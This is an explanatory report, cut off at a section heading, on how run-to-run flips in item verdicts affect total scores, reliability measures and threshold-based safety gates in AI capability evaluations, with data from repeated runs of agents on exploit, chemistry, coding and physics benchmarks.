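# Stable total scores and unstable item results in AI capability evaluations

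## How item results become a score, and a score a safety decision

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. It consists of items, each a question, task or challenge. Each complete run of the test gives every item a pass or fail verdict and produces a total score, the number or share of items the model passed. Suppose a model takes a 100-item test twice and passes 80 items both times. It may have passed 70 items in both runs, 10 only in the first, 10 only in the second and 10 in neither. The total score is then the same in both runs, but the flip rate, meaning the share of items whose verdict differs between two runs, is 20%. With two scores of 80, the flip rate can range from zero, if the model fails the same 20 items twice, to 40%, if it fails no item twice.

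*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows this kind of cancellation in real data. Yorke used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge which of two other models had better answered each of 500 prompts, and ran the judge three times on the same answers. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 on a 100-point scale. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between two runs. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Yorke was measuring a judge rather than a dangerous capability, and each prompt had three possible outcomes instead of two, but item changes cancel out in the same way in both cases.

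The judge's verdicts changed even though Yorke had set its temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the usual explanation: computers round numbers differently when they add them in a different order, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling and how the chips schedule their work. Agents, which are models that use tools and act in several steps, vary for other reasons too. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, name plugin errors, rate limits, timeouts, retries and loose matching rules in the scoring program.

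### From an item to a gate

An evaluation for a dangerous capability starts from a threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists what the evaluator should establish: the harmful outcome, the actor who would bring it about and their existing resources, the bottleneck the model removes, and the obstacles that remain. The evaluator then writes or picks items that represent steps toward the harm. In a cybersecurity test, an item may be a deliberately vulnerable server from which the model has to extract a secret string.

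The model makes one or more attempts at each item. A program, a person or another model grades the attempts, and the evaluator uses a rule to turn each item's grades into a verdict. The evaluator then adds up the verdicts and compares the total with a threshold, and the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it or test it further. A decision that depends on evaluation results is called a gate.

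The thresholds come from safety policies that developers publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without added safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment. A developer may also set a lower alert threshold to give early warning. Among public rules, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds.

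Most capability thresholds contain no number. They describe what someone could do with the model's help, so a person has to decide which score on which test counts as evidence that the model has reached the threshold. METR singled out xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A total score is therefore usually one input among several, and how much damage an unstable score can do depends on how heavily the developer weighs it.

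### The flip rate and the spread of the total

A model has some pass probability on each item: the chance that it passes on one attempt under fixed conditions. Write pᵢ for the pass probability on item i, and N for the number of items. Assume that each item gets one attempt per run and that the attempts are independent of one another. A flip on item i then happens in two ways, pass followed by fail or fail followed by pass. Each has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding them and averaging over the test gives the expected flip rate:

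F = (1/N) Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

An item that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to the total score's variance between runs. An item with a pass probability of one half adds the most, because its result differs in half of all pairs of runs.

The same quantity fixes how much the total moves. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the verdict on item i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), exactly half its chance of flipping. Variances of independent quantities add up, and the total share is the sum of the verdicts divided by N, so

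Var(total share) = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = F/(2N)

and the standard deviation of the total share is √(F/(2N)). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives this variance in the form of the average per-question variance divided by the number of questions; the flip rate is that average, doubled.

Counting flips gives the same result more intuitively. The gap between two runs is the number of items that went from fail to pass minus the number that went from pass to fail. Each flip is equally likely to move the gap up or down by one, so the gap behaves like a random walk with one step per flip. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips, which is slower than the growth in the number of items, N. The following figures assume a flip rate of 20%.

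| Items in the test | Expected flips between two runs | Standard deviation of the total | Typical gap between two runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 | 9.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 50 | 10 | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 20 | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 100 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

On the 500-item test, a hundred verdicts change but the total shifts by only about two points, so someone who saw only the headline score would think the results were stable. On the 12-item test, two or three verdicts change and the total shifts by one item or more, so even the total is unstable. Small tests are common where tasks are long and expensive to build. Wang observes that leading agent evaluations often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and that one of them, Terminal-Bench, has fewer than 100.

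Data from a related setting fit the formula reasonably well. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a language model graded machine-written exam questions a second or third time, and its pass or fail verdict flipped on 2.6% to 6.6% of the items, depending on the question format. A batch's pass rate moved by 1.8 points on average and by 8 points at most, in a batch of 50. At a flip rate of 6%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points for the gap between two gradings of 50 items. An 8-point gap is a little over twice that, roughly what one would expect from the most extreme of the 19 regraded batches. The comparison is loose because the batches were not a random sample. They were regraded for operational reasons, in many cases after errors in the first pass.

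Models with the same average total can have different flip rates, F. Suppose three models each pass 80 of 100 items on average. The first passes the same 80 every time, so its flip rate is zero. The second always passes 60 items and passes each of the other 40 with probability 0.5, which gives the 20% flip rate from the opening example. The third passes every item with probability 0.8 and has a flip rate of 32%, the highest possible at that average. Rabanser and colleagues measure this property as outcome consistency, the mean of (2pᵢ − 1)² over the items, which equals 1 − 2F when there are many runs. The three models score 1, 0.6 and 0.36.

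Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the same research group submitted to the US standards agency, points out that a developer can target a fix when a model fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when the failures change from run to run. For dangerous capabilities, this reasoning applies to the tasks a model passes. Defenders can work from a list of the attack steps a model completes if it reliably completes the same few, but if the steps vary, a list from one run will be incomplete.

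The formula assumes that items vary independently. A server fault or a new version of the grading program can push many items in the same direction at once, which moves the total by more than √(F/(2N)). The spread is also hard to estimate from the totals alone. Wang simulated 100 items with five runs each and estimated the variance of the total both from the five totals and from the item-level results. The estimate from the totals was about 500 times as variable as the one from the item-level results.

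### Repeating attempts, and the items nobody wrote

If every item gets K attempts in a run and the evaluator averages them, the variance of the total falls to F/(2NK). Ten attempts at each of 12 items reduce the standard deviation from 9.1 points to 2.9. Setting the temperature to zero can also reduce run-to-run variance, without extra attempts, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Its example is a true-or-false test with pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every item above one half becomes a sure pass and every item below it a sure fail. This eliminates the run-to-run variance but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. In other cases the average score shifts as well.

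The variance between items matters because the items themselves are a sample. Miller treats the questions in a test as a draw from a large unseen population of similar questions, and splits the score on each into a mean xᵢ and a random part εᵢ. The variance of the total then has two terms:

Var(total) = (Var(x) + average Var(ε)) / N

The first term reflects the luck of having picked these items and not others. The second, F/(2N), is the run-to-run part. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its guidance on statistical models for evaluation, names the two questions behind these terms. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

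The flip formula covers only accuracy on the benchmark's own items. For the model with 60 certain items and 40 coin tosses, the variance between items is 0.06 and the run-to-run variance is 0.10. On a 12-item test with that mix, the score's standard deviation is 9.1 points if the items are fixed and 11.5 points if the choice of items also varies. Ten attempts per item lower the second figure to 7.6 points, and more attempts cannot bring it below 7.1. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that an evaluator with a fixed budget should add items before adding attempts. In their example, where items differ much more than repeated attempts do, 100 items with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 items with 40 attempts each. An evaluator who has only a dozen realistic cyberattack scenarios cannot add items, and can only run more attempts on each one.

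If a safety threshold is a score on a particular test, only the run-to-run uncertainty matters. If the score is a proxy for a general ability to attack computer systems, both uncertainties matter, and a stable total on a short test is weaker evidence of that ability than it looks.

### Reliable scores, unreliable verdicts

Psychologists dealt with unstable scores long before anyone tested a language model. Classical test theory, from the early twentieth century, writes an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

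X = T + E

The true score is the average that the test-taker would get over endless repetitions. For a model on a fixed test it is the mean of the pass probabilities, and the error has the standard deviation √(F/(2N)). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter in a textbook on measuring AI, defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

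Nobody can observe T, so testers estimate the ratio indirectly. One way is to give the same group the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation is called test-retest reliability. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models and distinguishes it from parallel-forms reliability, which is the agreement between different versions of a test that should measure the same thing, such as the same question reworded.

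Reliability in this sense depends on both the test and the group taking it. Suppose a group of models, ranging from small, old ones to the newest, has true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each model has a flip rate of 20% on a 500-item test. The error variance is 2 square points and the true variance is 225, so reliability is 0.99, even though one in five of each model's verdicts still changes from run to run. If the same test is used to compare only models of similar strength, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability drops to 0.67, although the flip rate is still 20%. If the diverse group takes a 12-item test with the same flip rate, reliability is 0.73.

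A total score can be reliable even when individual item results are not, because it combines many of them. In the simulated benchmark of the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, a single graded response has a reliability of about 0.09. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test K times as long, ρ_K = Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of the original. For 100 such items, it gives 0.91. According to the chapter, however, high reliability across a whole group of models can conceal poor precision at the top. Once the strongest models pass nearly every item, the test no longer distinguishes between them. This result follows from item response theory, a family of models that predict each verdict from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. It matters for safety decisions because frontier models are the ones developers have to make those decisions about.

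A correlation close to 1 between runs means that models kept their places relative to one another, but it is very little evidence about single answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports cross-run correlations of at least 0.965 for questionnaire scales on which 25 models described themselves. These scales measure self-description, not capability, but an evaluator might quote a similar figure to show that a capability test is dependable. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a related problem in agent evaluation, where pooling scores from several tasks with different averages counts the gaps between tasks as signal and so gives a higher reliability than any single task has.

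To find out whether one model gives the same verdicts twice, the comparison has to stay inside that model. The intraclass correlation does this when the groups are items and the repeated observations are attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues define it as

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between items and σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same item. They adopt the usual bands: 0.75 or more is good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, anything lower poor. Their illustration is a pair of agents that both answer 73% of the questions correctly, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. In terms of flips, the first agent changes about 13% of its verdicts between runs and the second about 28%. A low value can also mean that the items hardly differ in difficulty, so it does not always point to an erratic model.

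NIST found the same contrast between two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which has questions about whether an argument is valid. The models' answers to individual table questions were more consistent than their answers to individual fallacy questions, and the table questions differed more from one another.

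Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of verdicts after allowing for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sets agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but spread its passes at random. In the opening example, the runs agree on 80 of 100 items. Two unrelated sets of verdicts, each with 80% passes, would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. The intraclass correlation for the same model is 0.06/0.16, also 0.375. The two match because, for repeated runs of one model with pass or fail verdicts, both have an expected value of about 1 − F/(2p̄(1 − p̄)), where p̄ is the average pass probability. A model with a kappa of 0.375 can therefore belong to a group whose total scores have a reliability of 0.99.

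Yorke reports a weighted kappa of 0.763 for the repeated GPT-4.1 runs, which gives partial credit for near misses on a five-step scale. It is not directly comparable with the 0.375 above.

None of these measures shows whether a verdict is correct. A grader with a constant bias towards long answers will be perfectly consistent. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, addresses this by splitting the cases on which all attempts agree into those the model always gets right and those it always gets wrong.

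### Three rules for turning results into a decision

How much a flip matters at a gate depends on the rule that connects verdicts to the decision. The average-rate rule takes the mean over all attempts at all items and compares it with a threshold c. With xᵢⱼ equal to 1 if attempt j at item i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and with K attempts per item, the condition is

(1/(NK)) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≥ c

Under this rule, it does not matter which items the model passes, so flips in opposite directions cancel. Flips are a problem only when the model's true score is close to the threshold. With a flip rate of 20% and one attempt per item, a model whose true score is 5 points above c will score below c in about 13% of runs on a 50-item test, and in about one run in 5,000 on a 500-item test.

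*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows this on real exam papers. A model graded the work of 435 students four times. The group's mean varied by less than 0.1, and 49% of the students got the same total each time. Only 23 students (5.3%) passed in some gradings and failed in others, and their average score was 19.88 out of 40, just below the pass mark of 20. The grader's inconsistency did not affect whether students far from the pass mark passed. Similar inconsistency could change the safety decision for a model close to a danger threshold.

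Under the any-success rule an item counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The probability of that is

sᵢ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Evaluators often write the resulting score as pass@k. The any-success rule suits threats in which an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. It also fits the aim, which METR found in seven of the twelve company policies, of drawing out a model's full capability to avoid underestimating it. Its effect on stability depends on the item. If a model passes an item 80% of the time, five attempts make success practically certain, so the verdict almost never flips between runs. On an item the model passes 10% of the time, the verdict from a single attempt flips in 18% of pairs of runs. Ten attempts raise the chance of a solve to 65% and the flip rate to 45%. Hard items near the edge of a model's ability are often the most important in a danger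 test, and on these the any-success rule can make the verdict less repeatable than a single attempt would.

A stricter measure, which *CliniCARE-Bench* reports as pass^k, credits an item only if all k attempts succeed, which happens with probability pᵢ^k. It indicates whether a user can rely on the model. For a model that passes an item 80% of the time, pass@5 is above 99.9% and pass^5 is 33%.

The all-items rule works across the test instead of within an item: a threshold is met only if the model passes every item on a list. With independent items the probability is the product

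P(all items) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

When a model must pass every item, a gain on one item cannot make up for a loss on another. Suppose there are 12 items, each with a pass probability of 0.95. The flip rate is under 10% and the model passes 11.4 items on average, yet it passes all 12 in only 54% of runs, and two runs lead to opposite decisions about half the time. The contrast is greater if the model is certain to pass 11 items and passes the twelfth with probability 0.3. The flip rate is then 3.5% and the standard deviation of the total score is under 4 percentage points, but the decision differs in 42% of pairs of runs because it depends only on the twelfth item.

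Developers can also combine rules, for example by allowing several attempts at each item and requiring the model to solve every item. A model that solves each of 12 items with probability 0.8 per attempt will solve all 12 in 7% of runs with one attempt per item, and in 99.6% of runs with five.

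## Repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks

Repeating a test with the same model, tasks and settings shows how much the verdicts change by chance alone. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, did this on a test much like those that safety evaluators use. Their benchmark, KEX-bench, published in September 2026, has 25 Linux tasks and 20 Windows tasks. Each task requires an agent to turn a known flaw in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, into one working component of an attack. They ran most models once, but ran one pairing, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.4 model, five more times on each platform. Each of these extra runs began in a clean environment, with a sample program for every flaw as a starting point.

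The agent solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of the 25 tasks in the five Linux runs. Three of the totals are identical, yet the agent solved 21 different tasks at least once over the five runs. In the Windows runs, it solved 5, 6, 5, 3 and 5 of the 20 tasks, but only 7 different tasks across all five.

These counts limit how many verdicts can have stayed the same. The Linux runs produced 51 solves across 21 of the 25 tasks. The agent can have solved at most seven tasks every time, because an eighth would leave too few solves for each of the others to have one. At least 14 of the 25 verdicts therefore changed at least once. On Windows, the weakest run solved three tasks, so the agent solved at most three every time, and between four and seven of the 20 verdicts changed.

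If the agent had the same chance of solving every Linux task, it would be expected to solve about 23 different tasks over five runs. If it could solve only a fixed set of tasks, it would solve no more than the 13 in its best run. It actually solved 21, which is close to the equal-chance figure. On Windows, it would be expected to solve 15 in the equal-chance case and no more than 6 in the fixed-set case. It actually solved 7, which is close to the fixed-set figure.

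Grading errors are an unlikely cause. A program decides each verdict by inspecting the kernel, and Jang and colleagues checked the Linux version on 108 test cases, three times each, and found no unexpected results. The difference between the platforms is harder to explain because the Windows tasks had different tools, a different prompt and a higher limit on tool calls, any of which could have made the results steadier.

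### Verdict changes on other tests

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller item-level record. The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions on the chemistry of water. To answer each one, an agent must write an input file for the simulation program PHREEQC, run the simulation and find the right number in the output. GPT-5.1 scored 54.0%, 49.0%, 55.5% and 48.0% in four runs. It got 42 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time, so only 41% of the questions had the same result in all four runs. It got 44 questions right once, 34 twice and 40 three times.

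The remaining 59% is larger than the flip rate, which compares two runs at a time. According to the same counts, two runs disagreed on 32% of the questions on average. (The counts imply a mean score of 50.0%, while the four totals average 51.6%, so the two sets of figures probably come from slightly different versions of the results.)

GPT-5.1 was also the least steady of the five models that Zhang and colleagues reran, and the only one with published item-level results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores stayed between 83.5% and 84.5%. The three reruns of GPT-5.2 scored within 1.5 points of each other, but that is weak evidence that its item results were stable. If they flipped as often as GPT-5.1's, three total scores would still be that close about 7% of the time.

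Verdicts changed much less in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026). In each of its 28 tasks, a model writes a single response, such as a configuration file for particle-physics software, with no tools and no second try. Singh and Vempati ran each of ten models five times on a local workstation. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 231 (82.5%) had the same verdict in all five runs. The standard deviation of a model's number of passes averaged 0.94 tasks, and no model's best and worst runs differed by more than three tasks.

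Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, found similar stability on longer tasks. The November 2026 study ran a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on 128 software-repair tasks, four times in each of two sessions. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 in the second, and the number of successes per task correlated at 0.92 between sessions. It solved 10 tasks in all eight attempts, 83 in none, and 35 in some but not all.

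The correlation of 0.92 is between sums of four attempts, which are more stable than the results of single attempts. Nguyen estimates that 34% of the variance in single attempts is within tasks and 66% is between tasks, so two single attempts at each task would correlate at about 0.66.

Results on short questions can be even more stable. In *CodeCrash* (2025), 17 models answered questions about the inputs and outputs of small programs, three times each. Of 241,944 combinations of model, question and test condition, 95.78% had the same verdict all three times.

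The table puts these results on a common scale. The share of items with a changed verdict grows with the number of runs, so the flip rate is better for comparison. Where a study gives only summary counts, the table shows a range covering every pattern of passes consistent with those counts.

| Test | Items | Runs | Items with a changed verdict | Flip rate between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, Linux | 25 | 5 | 56–84% | 23–50% |
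| Jang and colleagues, Windows | 20 | 5 | 20–35% | 9–18% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 200 | 4 | 59% | 32% |
| Singh and Vempati, ten models | 28 | 5 | 17.5% | 7–11% |
| Nguyen | 128 | 8 | 27% | about 10.5% |
| *CodeCrash*, 17 models | 800–1,279 | 3 | 4.2% | 2.8% |

### Sources of variation between runs

The most familiar source of variation between runs is sampling, the random element in how a model chooses words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word, which should in theory make its output repeatable.

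Atil, Chittams and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Stability*, were among the first to test this. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, five times each, at temperature zero and with fixed random seeds. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored between 70% and 77%, and it gave the same answer all five times on only 63 questions. It did so on 99% of the European history questions. Counting disagreements somewhat overstates how often results flipped between right and wrong, because two different wrong answers count as a disagreement even though both fail.

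The remaining variation comes partly from rounding differences in the hardware. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text builds on that word. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect in a 2025 study, which the research organisation TAIRC summarises in its article *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*. They always selected the most probable word and changed only the number of requests processed together (the batch size), the number of chips or the chip generation. In one configuration, accuracy differed by up to 9% and response length by roughly 9,000 tokens (word fragments).

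An evaluator who uses a company's hosted model usually cannot control any of this. According to the same article, Anthropic warns users that outputs can vary at temperature zero, and Google Cloud describes a fixed seed as a best-effort measure.

When agents are tested, the test environment can also make results vary between runs. Under a time limit, whether an attempt passes can depend on how fast it runs. In Nguyen's experiments with a larger, 31-billion-parameter model, the time limit ended 12.6% of attempts in one setting, so a slower server could have changed some results. It ended only 0.3% of the small model's attempts. Length limits have a similar effect. In the particle-physics test, the model with the most variable scores, Gemma 4 26B, reached its length limit in 20 of 140 responses. Jang and colleagues repeated five failed Windows tasks with the limit on tool calls raised from 300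 to 600, and the agent solved one of them at call 317. They had also told it more firmly to keep going, so the higher limit may not be the only reason it succeeded.

### Why some tests are steadier than others

Items with pass probabilities near 0 or 1 rarely flip under the flip-rate formula. Nguyen's small model always passed or always failed 93 of 128 tasks, and most of those were tasks it always failed. Across all the workstation experiments, 93% of the small model's unsolved attempts ended with a patch that failed the tests, typically after about a minute and a half.

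Verdicts can therefore be stable because most of the test is too hard for the model. If a stronger model solved half of those 83 tasks about half the time, its score and its flip rate would both rise. Evaluators should expect this pattern when a model begins to acquire a dangerous skill, because it will occasionally succeed on tasks it used to fail every time. Flips become rarer again once the model routinely succeeds on those tasks.

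Longer tasks give two runs more points at which to diverge. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents on the same tasks. Claude was the most consistent of four models in the number of steps it took, with a coefficient of variation of 17.7%, but its commands and its finished patches both had average similarity scores of only 0.13 between runs. Different patches can still pass the same tests, so these scores measure how far the runs diverged, not how often a task's result changed between pass and fail.

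The chemistry benchmark shows a more direct link between length and verdicts. When the simulator's output was at most 10,000 characters, 47% of the questions had mixed results across the four runs. The share rose to 74% for outputs of 20,000 to 50,000 characters, and all seven questions with outputs of 50,000 to 100,000 characters had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to having to choose which sections of a long output to read. For outputs over 100,000 characters, the share fell to between 60% and 69%, partly because GPT-5.1 got some of those questions wrong every time. Atil and colleagues had also found that models that wrote longer responses were less consistent from run to run. Length is not decisive, though, since Nguyen's agent made about 14 tool calls per attempt and still had a low flip rate.

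Scoring also affects how often results change between runs. The chemistry questions have four options, so a model that guesses blindly passes a quarter of the time. Its result on a question switches between pass and fail in 37.5% of pairs of runs, which is above GPT-5.1's average rate. A coding agent is very unlikely to guess a patch that passes hidden tests, so tasks it can't solve keep failing.

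A strict pass mark can make total results vary more between runs. Singh and Vempati gave each response a partial-credit score from 0 to 1 and separately marked it pass or fail, with a pass requiring every critical field to be right. A response with the wrong beam energy could earn most of the credit and still fail. One response failed with a score of 0.96, while another passed with 0.79 on a different task. From run to run, a model's mean score had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Its pass count varied by 0.94 tasks out of 28, or 3.4 points.

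These studies differ in model, task and scoring, and none of them varied one factor while holding the others fixed. They therefore show which explanations are plausible but not how much each contributes.

### Average success and success in every run

*Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models on Deterministic Programming Tasks* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models' average success rate over repeated runs with the share of problems they solved in every run. According to *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, the study tested 16 models on 100 programming problems, with two prompt templates and five runs of each. The average success rate was higher by as much as 17.8 percentage points, and some closely matched models changed places in the ranking.

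A problem solved in four of five runs adds 0.8 to the average number solved per run and nothing to the number solved in every run. No single problem can widen the gap between the two by more than that, so a gap of 17.8 points means that at least roughly a fifth of the problems were solved in some runs but not in others.

This gap can differ greatly between more recent models. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that repair software by editing code and operating the running program through its screen. On 29 tasks involving computer games, GPT-6-Astra solved 11 at the first attempt and 10 of those again in both later attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol solved three at the first attempt and only one of those in both later attempts. The numbers are small, but in this test the stronger model also repeated its successes much more consistently.

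In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, the number of tasks that a model completes every time it is run shows how many harmful tasks it can complete reliably. A low number doesn't show that the model is safe if an attacker can retry.

### The sampling-noise objection

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still doubt that they matter. If each item has a fixed pass probability, some verdicts will flip between runs, just as repeated coin tosses give different results. On this view, the flips are ordinary sampling noise, and a gate requires only enough runs to estimate the average.

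The data fit the first half of the objection well. For the Linux exploit tasks, the formula for the spread of a total, which allows only for chance variation, predicts a standard deviation between 6.8 and 10.0 points, depending on the flip rate. The observed figure was 7.2. For Windows, the prediction is 4.7 to 6.7 points and the observed figure was 5.5. GPT-5.1's four chemistry totals had a standard deviation of 3.7 points against a predicted 2.8, which is an unremarkable difference for four runs. Nguyen's two sessions differed by 1.17 points, less than the predicted standard deviation of 1.44. So few runs could hide a moderate amount of extra variation, but chance alone could explain these totals.

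The average score is enough for a gate decision if the gate uses an average, if the tasks are equally good evidence of danger, and if the evaluator has measured the average precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on. Suppose a gate required added safeguards at a score of 50% on the Linux tasks. The mean of the five runs, 40.8%, is nearly three standard errors below that threshold. But in one of the five runs the agent solved 13 tasks, or 52%, and a developer who had made only that run would have decided that the safeguards were required. Averaging repeated runs solves this problem without anyone needing to know which tasks had changed result between runs.

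Repeating runs helps less if the gate is about a general skill. For the Windows tasks, Jang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 17.2% to 30.8% when they consider only variation between runs, and 9.0% to 41.0% when they resample the tasks instead. More runs on the same 20 tasks would do little to narrow the second interval.

The objection fails when an attacker can try again. Some of the variation comes from the test setup and will not recur after release, but much of it comes from the model's own behavior and will recur with each new user. Over five runs, the Codex agent solved 84% of the Linux tasks at least once, about twice its average rate of 41%. On Windows it solved 35% at least once, against an average of 24%. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked, so these higher figures matter if the attacker can make five attempts.

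Those figures cannot be calculated from the average. With the same five Linux totals, the agent could have solved as few as 13 different tasks or as many as 25. Treating flips as sampling noise does not justify discarding this information, because the noise model assigns each item its own pass probability.

The average is also not enough when success on a single task would be alarming. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts in an experiment like Nguyen's. An evaluator would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. Two modified versions of the agent Nguyen tested later solved 7 of the 83 tasks that the original had never solved, succeeding in 10 of 664 attempts. Nguyen does not count these successes as new abilities, because an unchanged agent with a small chance of solving each task could have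 produced them.

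## The same question with irrelevant text or new wording

Rerunning an unchanged test shows only how much results vary when the question stays the same. Outside a test, users phrase the same request differently, and an agent may read it after pages of unrelated logs or search results. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much such differences change a model's results.

### Meaningless text before the question

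Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put nonsense text before benchmark questions. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words, which were random strings of three to eight letters, and screened out any that occur regularly in English. They assembled these pseudo-words into ten contexts of about 21,000 characters each. A model answered every question 20 times without a context and 20 times with one, twice for each of the ten contexts.

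The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice tests of academic subjects, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions, and SimpleQA Verified has questions with short factual answers. Of the eight models tested, most answered without reasoning through the problem first, and the others used their lowest reasoning setting.

For item i, let Δᵢ be the pass probability with context, averaged over the ten contexts, minus the pass probability without it. The change in the total score is the average of Δᵢ, so gains on some items cancel losses on others. The instability measure drops the signs before averaging:

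INS = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

A second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss among the tenth of items that the context hurt most.

Neither measure is a flip rate. Suppose a context moves an item's pass probability from p to q. One attempt under each condition then gives different verdicts with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the ordinary flip rates under the two conditions. Only the last term comes from the context. A shift of 10 points adds one percentage point to the chance of a flip, while a shift of 50 points adds 25. A context or a new wording therefore causes many additional flips only if it shifts some items by a large amount.

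Both measures would be above zero even if the context had no effect. If an item's pass probability is 0.5 in both conditions, its pass rates over 20 attempts in each will differ by about 12.5 points on average by chance. To estimate this noise, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang drew both the "with context" and the "without context" results for each item from its 20 context-free attempts and computed the two measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average of each measure from its observed value. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 6.7% and the noise 2.1%, which leaves 4.6%. The same correction reduced worst-tail degradation from 36.8 points to 26.2.

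This correction probably removes too much, because chance inflates the absolute value of a change when the true change is zero but hardly affects it when the true change is large. A separate check supports this. They picked the worst tenth of items using half of the attempts, then measured the loss on the other half. This loss was larger than the corrected figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

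The table shows a selection of the corrected results.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without context | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3% | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4% | 21.4 |
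| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6% | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.20 are the clearest cases of gains on some questions canceling losses on others. Their overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro hardly changed, but their accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. The two most extreme figures, an instability of 13.6% and a loss of 53.2 points, are weaker examples because the total score also changed. Gemini's total on GPQA, for instance, rose by 8.5 points.

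### Which items changed, and what reduced the effect

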